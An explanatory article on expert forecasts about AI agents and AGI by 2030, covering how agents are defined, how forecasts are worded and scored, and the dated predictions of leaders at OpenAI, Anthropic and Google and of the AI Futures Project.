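# Expert predictions about AI agents by 2030 and how to weigh them

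## What counts as an AI agent, and what makes a prediction about one testable?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human direction. Most current agents are built around a large language model, as are chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, but the model in an agent can also choose actions, such as running a program, opening a web page or editing a file. Software around the model, called a harness, carries out each action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next one. This repeats until the system reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way on computer programs.

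Researchers, company executives and forecasters have published many predictions about what AI agents will do by 2030. Some expect agents to carry out AI research on their own before the decade ends, while others expect assistants that still need supervision well into the 2030s. They disagree partly about the technology, but a good deal of the disagreement arises because they use the word "agent" differently and make predictions too vague for any later event to settle.

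### One word, two verdicts

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, once asked people on Twitter what an agent was and collected 211 definitions, which Google's Gemini model sorted into 13 groups. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) notes that in 1994 Michael Wooldridge repeated a colleague's complaint that the question embarrassed the field of agent research. Willison's own answer is that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". At an Anthropic event in May 2025, he heard a member of the company's staff define agents in nearly the same words, as "models using tools in a loop". He also quotes OpenAI's press material for an October event, which described a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user" without specifying how much work or how independently.

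In January 2025 Willison predicted that agents would disappoint their enthusiasts that year. In October, in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*, Willison (2025) called himself "entirely wrong" and accepted 2025 as the year of agents. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, rejected that label in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said one should think of an agent as "an employee or an intern that you would hire". By that standard, he said, the agents of 2025 did not work, because they lacked intelligence, operated computers poorly and did not retain what users told them. He guessed that fixing all this would take about a decade.

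Karpathy and Willison were describing much the same systems. Karpathy called Claude Code and Codex extremely impressive and used them daily. Willison (2025), in a note on the interview with the same title, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, agreed that agents able to replace a person were "definitely" not arriving in 2025. They still disagreed somewhat about capability, since Karpathy had found coding agents unhelpful on nanochat, a project of his with unusual code, while Willison was getting a lot out of them. But "year of agents" and "decade of agents" differ mostly in how they define an agent. Willison's own case shows this best. On 31 December, in his annual review *2025*, Willison (2025) marked the same January prediction as "half right" because the do-anything assistant of science fiction had not appeared, but useful tool-using systems had. Agents had improved since October,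 with new models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which should have made a prediction of disappointment look worse. He graded it more favorably because he was now using two definitions.

Like Karpathy, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has compared agents to employees. In *Three Observations*, he asked readers to picture an agent as a "real-but-relatively-junior virtual coworker", though one that needs much human supervision. The definition at the top of this section is closer to Willison's, and a system can meet it while falling far short of a colleague.

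### Capability and deployment

Karpathy's ten-year forecast is a capability forecast, a prediction of what a system will be able to do, whether or not anyone uses it. In a blog post of 6 January 2025, Altman made a deployment forecast, a prediction of how widely systems will be used or what economic effect they will have. According to NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*, he wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies".

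*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. (According to the study, language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it.) The researchers distinguish three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when widespread products use it; and when productivity or labour markets measurably change. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

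How long the gaps last is disputed. Electricity raised productivity in American factories two to four decades after it was first adopted, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Neither precedent fits agents exactly. Signing up for a website takes very little effort or money, whereas factory owners had to rebuild around the electric motor. But a capable enough agent might help with its own installation, which an electric motor could not do.

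### Five forms of statement

Newspapers tend to report every claim about the future as a prediction, including at least five kinds of statement that commit their authors to different things.

A point date, such as Karpathy's "about a decade", gives only a date, so readers can't tell how sure the speaker is. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, notes that one person "predicts" the year by which human-level AI is more likely than not, and another the year by which it is almost certain. A single forecaster could place those two years decades apart.

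A median with a range fixes this. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened, and the range shows how early or late it could plausibly happen. The median is easy to confuse with the mode, which is the most likely year. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 20% chance of falling in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 8% in 2031, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades and "never". The mode is 2028, but the median is 2031 because the chances don't add up to 50% until then. A headline that gave 2028 as the expert's most likely year would be accurate, even though the expert thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone will not fall in that year.

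Forecasters can give the probability that an event will happen by a fixed date, instead of naming the date when they expect it. In a 2025 round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts said 81% and another quarter said only 30%. Asking for a single date would have hidden most of that disagreement.

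A scenario is a connected story about how events could unfold. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known example about AI agents. Detail makes a scenario vivid but less likely to come true as written. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Planners can still use it to work out what they would need to prepare, even if one step turns out to be wrong. One correct step isn't enough to count the whole scenario as right.

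Some companies set goals for AI agents instead of predicting what they will do. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though Altman said, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. A goal carries no probability, so missing it does not make anybody a bad forecaster. It can still be more definite than talk of AGI, which is a reason Altman gave for preferring it. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying he would sooner define what the researcher is than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". But the company that sets and defines a goal may also judge whether it has been met. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached its earlier goal of an "automated research intern"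 able to do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction.

Any of the five may also be conditional, meaning that it applies only if some condition is met. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 60% chance by 2030 if governments and companies do not deliberately slow AI down, and 20% if they do. If she thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%, so quoting her at 60% overstates her view. If a slowdown does happen, the 60% forecast is neither right nor wrong, because its condition was not met.

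### Making a vague claim resolvable

Resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, that decide whether a forecast came true. Altman's sentence about the workforce had none, so readers can grade it in opposite ways. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, concluded a year later that none of it had happened. Someone who counts coding agents as junior staff could call it a success. Read literally, the sentence is compatible with any outcome, because Altman wrote "may".

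Start, then, from "agents will join the workforce", and repair it one word at a time. The numbers below are only illustrative.

1. *Agents.* Two strangers will argue over the noun, so describe the behaviour: an AI system completes a task with no human input between the assignment and the finished result.
2. *Work.* A spam filter would pass step 1. Require tasks that paid staff used to do, each of which takes a person at least an hour.
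3. *Workforce.* One enthusiastic start-up is not a workforce. Require that at least 20% of US companies with 250 or more employees each report 100 such tasks in a month.
4. *Will.* Set a date: the month is October 2030.
5. *Says who?* Choose a polling firm now, agree the wording of its question now, and have it survey a random sample of these companies in November 2030. The percentage that the firm publishes settles the matter.
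6. *What if the poll goes wrong?* If fewer than 1,000 companies answer, or the firm no longer exists, the question is void.

The result is clumsy:

> Will a November 2030 poll by the agreed firm find that at least 20% of US companies with 250 or more employees had AI systems complete 100 or more qualifying tasks in October 2030? The poll must use a random sample of these companies and get at least 1,000 responses. A task qualifies if it is an hour or more of work that paid staff used to do, and the AI system completed it with no human input between assignment and result.

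Two people who disagree about AI agents would still resolve this question the same way, because the rule relies on a published figure. That figure could still be wrong, since managers may not know how often an employee stepped in when the system failed. The question also leaves out the second half of Altman's sentence, about whether agents "materially change the output of companies." That claim needs a separate, harder question, because someone would have to estimate what output would have been without agents.

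Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting platforms must replace "reaching AGI" with concrete, checkable criteria, which narrows what is being predicted. Narrower criteria are easier to meet, so the platforms' dates are probably earlier than those from surveys that use a broader definition. Precise criteria generally make it easier to agree on whether a prediction came true, but they also make the prediction somewhat less relevant, so readers need to check what the criteria leave out.

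### Scoring the answer

Once a question can resolve, a forecaster can assign a probability and others can score the forecast. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of 100 events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70 occur. A single event therefore provides very little evidence about calibration. Calibration is also not enough by itself. A person who knows that half of all questions resolve "yes" and answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't show which events are more likely.

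The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and $N$ is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't happen and 0.01 if it does. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster has to score below 0.25 to show any skill on yes-or-no questions.

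Confidence is expensive under this rule. A person who says 90% every time does better than the constant 50% only if more than 70% of the events happen. Nor does it pay to shade one's answers: if the true chance is $q$, the expected score is lowest when the forecaster says exactly $q$. (Some tournaments add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure, so scores from different sources need checking before anyone compares them.)

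Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. Most are generalists. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which the pooled forecasts of skilled generalists match or beat those of subject experts on well-specified questions.

### Why nobody has a record on AGI

These scoring methods have almost no data to use for AGI itself, because it is a one-time event. When Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, they could point to no forecast of its arrival that had come true. Forecasts do resolve when a deadline passes without AGI, but always in favor of whoever gave the lower probability. Someone who gave AGI a 1% chance by 2025 gets a Brier score of 0.0001, where lower is better, and someone who gave it 30% gets 0.09. Yet if AGI arrived in 2027, most people would say that the second forecaster had understood more. Until AGI arrives,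 the best score goes to whoever gives it the lowest probability, so the scores don't measure insight.

Even the arrival of human-level AI might not settle which forecasts were right, because forecasters have had different events in mind. AI Impacts gives the example of an interviewer who asked two researchers about human-level AI. Pei Wang took it to mean a machine that processes information on roughly human principles. Nils Nilsson changed the question to when AI could do around 80% of human jobs as well as people do, which could happen without the kind of machine Wang described.

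Old predictions help less than one would hope. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 of them and reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. Sarma and colleagues cite this finding without reservation, but AI Impacts had warned years earlier that errors in the analysis put it in doubt, so the finding is weak evidence.

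People who forecast well on short, precise questions may not forecast AGI well. A question such as "Will an AI system score above 90% on this exam by next year?" comes with a trend line and a close precedent, and the forecaster soon learns the answer and can correct a bad habit. Nobody gets that practice on an unprecedented event with a disputed definition. Sarma and colleagues also point to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured discussion. They take this as a sign that short-term skill may not transfer. But the disagreement shows only that at least one group was far off, not which one, and the superforecasters may have been right. It does rule out simply trusting the people with a good record over the people who know the subject. Sarma and colleagues find no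 empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise above the other.

AI Impacts judged these forecasts less reliable than many kinds of prediction but still potentially fairly informative. A practical way to check them is to ask the same people about milestones that will resolve within a year or two, such as a benchmark score or the length of task that an agent can finish. A good record on these questions is modest evidence that a person's AGI forecasts are reliable, while a bad one is a reason to adjust their longer-term forecasts, especially if the errors all run in the same direction.

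## What do the leaders of AI companies predict for agents by 2030?

As of December 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia have about a dozen unresolved predictions about agents. Most concern AI research, because these companies expect research agents to bring about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. If that happened, most other predictions about agents would probably come true sooner too. Nearly all the dates fall between early 2027 and late 2029, but the leaders agree less than this suggests, because they are predicting different events. OpenAI's main target alone has several versions.

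### OpenAI's automated researcher

On a livestream in October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes him as calling it "plausible" that by then "we have a legitimate AI researcher". "Plausible" could mean a 20% or a 70% chance, and it is unclear what would count as a "legitimate" researcher.

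Later descriptions of the AI researcher differ on how independently it would work. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took Altman to mean an AI that handles entire research projects autonomously. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center". Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, describes this as a system of many agents that can work indefinitely. According to Fortune (2026), the AI researcher would set its own research questions. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a system that "can work under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend).

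A supervised system could run experiments on questions people give it, but a system that sets its own questions would have to do the high-level planning that OpenAI's agents hardly do now. OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of that output in August 2026. Even on well-defined work, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

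OpenAI partly controls whether it meets this target. The company decides how much computing power to devote to it and what the automated researcher has to do. As with the research intern, it may also judge whether the result qualifies. It could also decide not to meet the target, since it has promised to slow or stop development if it can't make its systems safe enough. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, outsiders may be unable to tell whether OpenAI failed to build one or chose to wait.

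### Anthropic on longer tasks and self-built successors

Anthropic expects that in 2027 "AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks", if the recent growth in time horizons continues. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, usually uses a rate of 50%. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the time horizon of its Claude models was about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Anthropic says the horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months.

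This forecast leaves more room for a slowdown than it seems to. If "weeks" means at least two working weeks, or 80 hours, the horizon has to double about 2.7 times from 12 hours. At the recent pace of four months per doubling, it would reach 80 hours in February 2027, 11 months after March 2026. At the older pace of seven months, it would get there around October 2027. The forecast would fail only if the doubling time rose to nearly eight months, about twice the recent figure and slightly longer than the older one.

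Measuring an 80-hour horizon is the harder problem. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, because that was about the longest that METR's tasks could measure. Nobody will know whether a model has reached 80 hours unless someone builds a set of much longer tasks and pays people to do them for comparison. Anthropic also describes tasks of that length as ones that models can "reliably" complete, which overstates a 50% success rate.

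Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is the only one of these leaders to have put probabilities on his forecast. In May 2026, in issue 455 of his newsletter *Import AI* (Clark, 2026), he gave a chance of about 60% that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) would be able to train its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. He gave a 30% chance for 2027.

Clark separates the engineering of AI systems from the ideas behind them, and argues that AI can already automate most of the engineering, perhaps all of it. On SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. But when AI agents tried to improve small language models by further training, the best scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for versions made by skilled people. His case is weaker on ideas. He conceded that AI had not yet shown transformative creativity,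 and that no newer flash of insight from an AI system had replaced Move 37, the famous move DeepMind's AlphaGo made against a Go champion ten years earlier. But he thinks the field mostly advances when people scale a system up, see what breaks and fix it, which takes few radical ideas, and he may well be right. Still, nearly all his measurements are of engineering, so they are weak evidence of when AI will produce the ideas, and his 60% estimate has to cover both.

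NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* reports that in October he said it was "more likely" that full RSI would become possible in 2027, whereas he used to favour 2028. He gave no new probability. His figures from May imply a 30% chance for 2027 and about the same for 2028, so his median fell in 2028, but neither year was more likely than the other. The October statement could mean that he now puts the chance by the end of 2027 above 50%, or only that 2027 has become his single most likely year, perhaps at 35%.

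Part of his reason was TasteVal, P-Zero Research's test of "research taste", the judgement needed to choose experiments and interpret their results. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) reports that each model received eight problems from AI development and proposed experiments. The same coding agent ran every model's experiments and returned the results for the model to interpret. The researchers compared 20 models with the best attempts of 24 human experts. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the human result with 2.3 times less computing for experiments, and this kind of efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025.

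That rate is very uncertain. The researchers' range for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, which implies growth of about 5-fold to 130-fold in a year. Exame also reports a second measure, the quality of the final result, which doubled only every 14.6 months. The models never had to choose a problem worth studying or train a new AI system, and a model would need to do both to build its successor. TasteVal is decent evidence that one missing skill is improving, but it does not justify moving the whole forecast by a year. Clark also cited recent results in mathematics that looked creative, and these are probably more relevant to the doubt he had in May.

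To confirm Clark's forecast beyond dispute, a company would have to publish an account of a frontier model that trained a better successor while no human chose the data, designed the experiments or fixed the failures. A company might have a model capable of this but never let it try, because frontier training runs cost so much. Clark also wrote of a system that "could plausibly" build its successor, and people could disagree about whether a system meets that description. He is clearer than most forecasters about failure. If the forecast hasn't come true by the end of 2028, he says he will conclude that the current technology has a fundamental deficiency that only human invention can fix.

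His company, Anthropic, is more guarded. In June it drew a timeline of its own work and dated the final stage, in which agents build and train models themselves, "20XX?". In November, shortly before it sold shares to the public, it treated an AI that develops its successors without human help as an extreme possibility and gave no date, according to Heute's *KI entwickelt sich bald selbst, warnt Anthropic*.

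### Amodei and Hassabis on AGI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". He defines it as a system that surpasses the most capable humans in the world and completes tasks of hours, days or weeks as a smart employee would. It also runs in millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes his definition at length. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called powerful AI "likely" if the scaling laws, by which models improve as companies train them with more computing power, continue "for only a year or two longer", which means until between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

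The title of Redwood Research's post indicates that Anthropic had earlier expected this by early 2027, so that forecast has only months left. At Davos in January 2025, Amodei said AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly every task in two to three years, or by January 2028 at the latest, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. His June forecast moves both ends of that range back by about half a year, a small delay for a forecast made 17 months earlier. His latest dated claim is about medicine rather than agents. In a November video for investors, he said that cancer and Alzheimer's would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*.

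Demis Hassabis has moved in the opposite direction, and much further. He co-founded the laboratory that is now Google DeepMind, and Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) gives his present job as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In October 2026 he told the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that he expected AGI in two to three years, so in 2028 or 2029. Ten months earlier he had said five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The far end of his range has moved from about 2035 to 2029. (Free Press Journal warns that outlets disagree about his earlier estimates, so the exact path is uncertain.)

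Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Exame reports a different version, in which the system is trained only on what people knew by 1901 and must reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Both versions would be difficult to run, because one stray modern sentence in the training data could reveal the answer. A system that fails might still be able to do most people's jobs, since almost no human could pass either version.

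Amodei predicts an earlier date than Hassabis, even though Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires a system that surpasses the best humans and Hassabis's definition of AGI requires only human-level abilities. The difference in definitions therefore makes their disagreement larger. If powerful AI arrives by mid-2028, even the earliest date in Hassabis's range will be too late. They seem to disagree about how much remains to be invented. Amodei's forecast depends on the scaling laws holding for another year or two. Hassabis said in April that AI systems still could not learn continuously from experience, had weak memories and reasoned inconsistently, and he thinks researchers have to solve these problems before AGI.

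### Google and the treadmill

In October 2026, two of Google's leaders discussed different stages of recursive self-improvement (RSI), and neither gave a date for its end state. Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, said that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", as Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports. Later that month, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet said in an interview published by Kantrowitz, *Sundar Pichai*, that "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI". They described nearly the same practice, though their remarks sounded contradictory. Brin said that researchers and the model work "hand in hand" on the next version, and Pichai spoke of agents that help researchers in various parts of model development.

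The more serious conflict is with Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, the company's new flagship model, which the Russian technology site ixbt.com summarises in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). DeepMind relied largely on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, and found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human editing. DeepMind's index of model performance on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pichai, however, told Kantrowitz that giving Argon to Google's developers had produced "a steep point of inflection". Both could be true if the model makes programmers faster but research is limited by something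 else, such as computing power.

Pichai made one claim with a date. On Alphabet's 28 October earnings call, he said he expected RSI to bring further acceleration over the next twelve months, according to *2027* by the blogger therandomarchivist. DeepMind's index is already a reasonable way to check this. If the index is still rising in October 2027 at a rate DeepMind can't distinguish from the old one, there will be little evidence for the acceleration he expected.

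Outside evidence on Anthropic suggests a larger effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied the company in November and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing research. DeepMind's figures come to about 1.3 times its own earlier rate. The two companies use different measures, so the comparison is unreliable, but their results may be closer than "no acceleration" and "twice as fast" suggest.

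### Agents in use

Leaders make fewer and vaguer predictions about how widely people will use agents. Speaking about both capability and use at Amazon's re:Invent conference on 1 December 2026, Altman said that by the end of 2027 "what we expect AI to do will just have totally changed", according to Business Standard. He also called OpenAI's next class of models the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, and said that people with a good idea who learn to work with AI will build "totally astonishing" things in 2027. He gave an exact date but no specific event that readers could check for. His March 2028 target is much more informative, even though its definition has shifted.

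Tibo Sottiaux, who heads ChatGPT at OpenAI, predicted in October that agents would soon take most actions on the internet, according to nextbigwhat's *OpenAI’s head of ChatGPT says most Internet actions will soon be taken* (2026). "Soon" sets no deadline for judging the prediction, and "actions" is nearly as vague. An agent that compares 200 hotels may load thousands of pages before its owner books one room, so agents could account for most page requests while people still make most purchases. A usable version would name one kind of action, such as completed retail orders, and one company or agency to count it.

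Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has spoken of the company having 75,000 employees and 7.5 million agents within ten years, or 100 agents for each person. This is mostly a plan for his own company, and it runs well past 2030. Nvidia could also reach the figure by changing what it counts, since one agent can start dozens of others for a few minutes each. OpenAI uses a better unit, the eight-hour agent-workday. In mid-August 2026 its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour. A forecast in agent-workdays would be harder to meet with idle agents, though it still wouldn't measure the quality of the agents' work.

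The best-known forecast in the other direction is from Gartner, a research and advisory firm. In June 2025 it predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. This conflicts with hardly any of the executives' forecasts, though readers often contrast them. Companies can drop badly chosen projects while the technology improves, and total use will still rise if they start enough new ones. Gartner's forecast suggests, however, that a capable agent may take longer to become useful to a business than its makers expect. Gartner gave a percentage and a deadline, which is more than Sottiaux offered. But the forecast will be hard to check, because there is no public register of agent projects and the result will depend on whether one counts only projects under way in 2025 or also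 those started since.

### Which predictions can be settled?

The table sorts the open predictions by the last date on which they could come true. If a speaker gave a range, that date is the end of the range.

| Deadline | Speaker and date | Prediction | Probability given | Can anyone settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Anthropic, 2025 | Powerful AI | None | Yes, if no system comes close to the definition; a near miss would start an argument |
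| October 2027 | Pichai, October 2026 | RSI brings further acceleration | None | Partly, with DeepMind's own index |
| End of 2027 | Anthropic, June 2026 | AI capable of tasks that take a person weeks | None ("could", if the trend holds) | Yes, once someone builds longer tests |
| End of 2027 | Clark, May 2026 | A frontier model able to train its successor | 30%; higher since October, with no figure | Yes, if a company publishes such a run |
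| End of 2027 | Altman, December 2026 | Expectations of AI "totally changed" | None | No |
| End of 2027 | Gartner, June 2025 | Companies cancel over 40% of agent projects | None | Only with an agreed count of projects |
| January 2028 | Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | None | Only with an agreed list of tasks |
| March 2028 | OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | None ("plausible") | A goal; OpenAI may be its own judge |
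| Mid-2028 | Amodei, June 2026 | Powerful AI | None ("likely", if scaling continues) | As for early 2027 |
| End of 2028 | Clark, May 2026 | A frontier model able to train its successor | About 60% | Yes, if a company publishes such a run |
| October 2029 | Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | None | Only with an agreed test |
| Mid-2030s | Huang | 7.5 million agents at Nvidia | None | A goal; Nvidia does the counting |
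| None | Sottiaux, October 2026 | Agents take most actions on the internet | None | No |

Only Clark's two rows contain a number that anyone could score. The two forecasts aren't independent, because a model that can train its successor by the end of 2027 would fulfil both. If such a model arrives in 2027, his May figures earn Brier scores of 0.49 and 0.16, against 0.25 for a constant 50%. He would score badly on the first for being too cautious, even though he was right that the model was coming. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, he scores 0.09 and 0.36.

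The conditions also make some of these forecasts harder to prove wrong. If powerful AI hasn't appeared by mid-2028, Amodei can say that the scaling laws did not hold, and his statement will still be true. Testing his forecast therefore requires checking separately whether models kept improving with more computing power at the usual rate. If they did and powerful AI still didn't arrive, the forecast was wrong. The same applies to Anthropic's forecast about tasks that take weeks, although its condition and prediction are so similar that it amounts to little more than a prediction that an existing trend will continue.

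Four of the thirteen predictions come due at the end of 2027, and Anthropic's is the one most worth preparing to test. The test requires only some tasks of 80 hours or more and people to time on them, without any agreement about what counts as intelligence. Someone would have to start collecting those tasks early in 2027, since each one takes a skilled person at least two weeks to complete.

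## What do researchers outside company leadership predict, and why do they disagree?

Outside researchers give probabilities far more often than executives do, and their estimates vary more. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, predicted that AI able to replace every researcher at an AI company would probably arrive in 2027. Later that month Ege Erdil, who had debated the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

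The 13-year gap between those dates overstates the disagreement, because the two men were predicting different events. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) compares their predictions for a single event, an intelligence explosion (a burst of recursive self-improvement) that produces, before 2029, AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50% and Erdil around 20%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference, and it isn't one for anyone deciding whether to prepare. Their odds still differ by a factor of at least four, mostly because they disagree on a few questions of fact.

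### The AI Futures Project's milestones

Kokotajlo and his colleagues forecast three milestones. The first, an automated coder, is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The second, a superhuman AI researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The third, "top-expert-dominating AI", beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

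Nobody will observe the first two directly, because a company never has to choose between its staff and its AI. The automated coder is also a lower bar than its name suggests. A company that runs thousands of agents might lose more by giving them up than by giving up its engineers, even if every engineer is better than any single agent.

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have revised their forecasts four times since *AI 2027*:

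| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | Later than 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestone changes twice down the table, so only neighbouring rows with the same milestone show a real revision. Kokotajlo's April 2026 revision comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's comes from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August the AI Futures Project said its timelines were only slightly shorter.

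In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in significant part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Eleven months later, the group raised that estimate and moved its forecast earlier, mainly because of METR's November study of Anthropic, in which the researchers guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

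Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI by itself has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. (METR's central estimate is 1.9 times, and counting only 80% of the extra 0.9 gives 1.72.) In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance before 2028.

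When a model gave a result only a 4% chance, there is reason to doubt both the model and the result. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3 times. At that level AI's part would be about 1.24, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz. So the true speed-up could be within METR's own range and still be hardly surprising.

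The group checked its forecast with several simple extrapolations and with its full model, and the results ran from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods start from Anthropic's data or from METR's interpretation of it. The group published in a hurry and admitted that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the broad conclusions.

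All of this assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, the forecasters call for an industry-wide pause, and their forecast would not apply if one happened.

### How 2027 became 2034

On 12 October 2026, four weeks before that update, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) wrongly reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Neither year was his median.

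In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was their most likely year (the mode) at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's own median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. Scott Alexander, one of his co-authors, had already acknowledged this gap on the day of publication, when he asked in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* whether they really thought things would move this fast, and answered "Sort of no".

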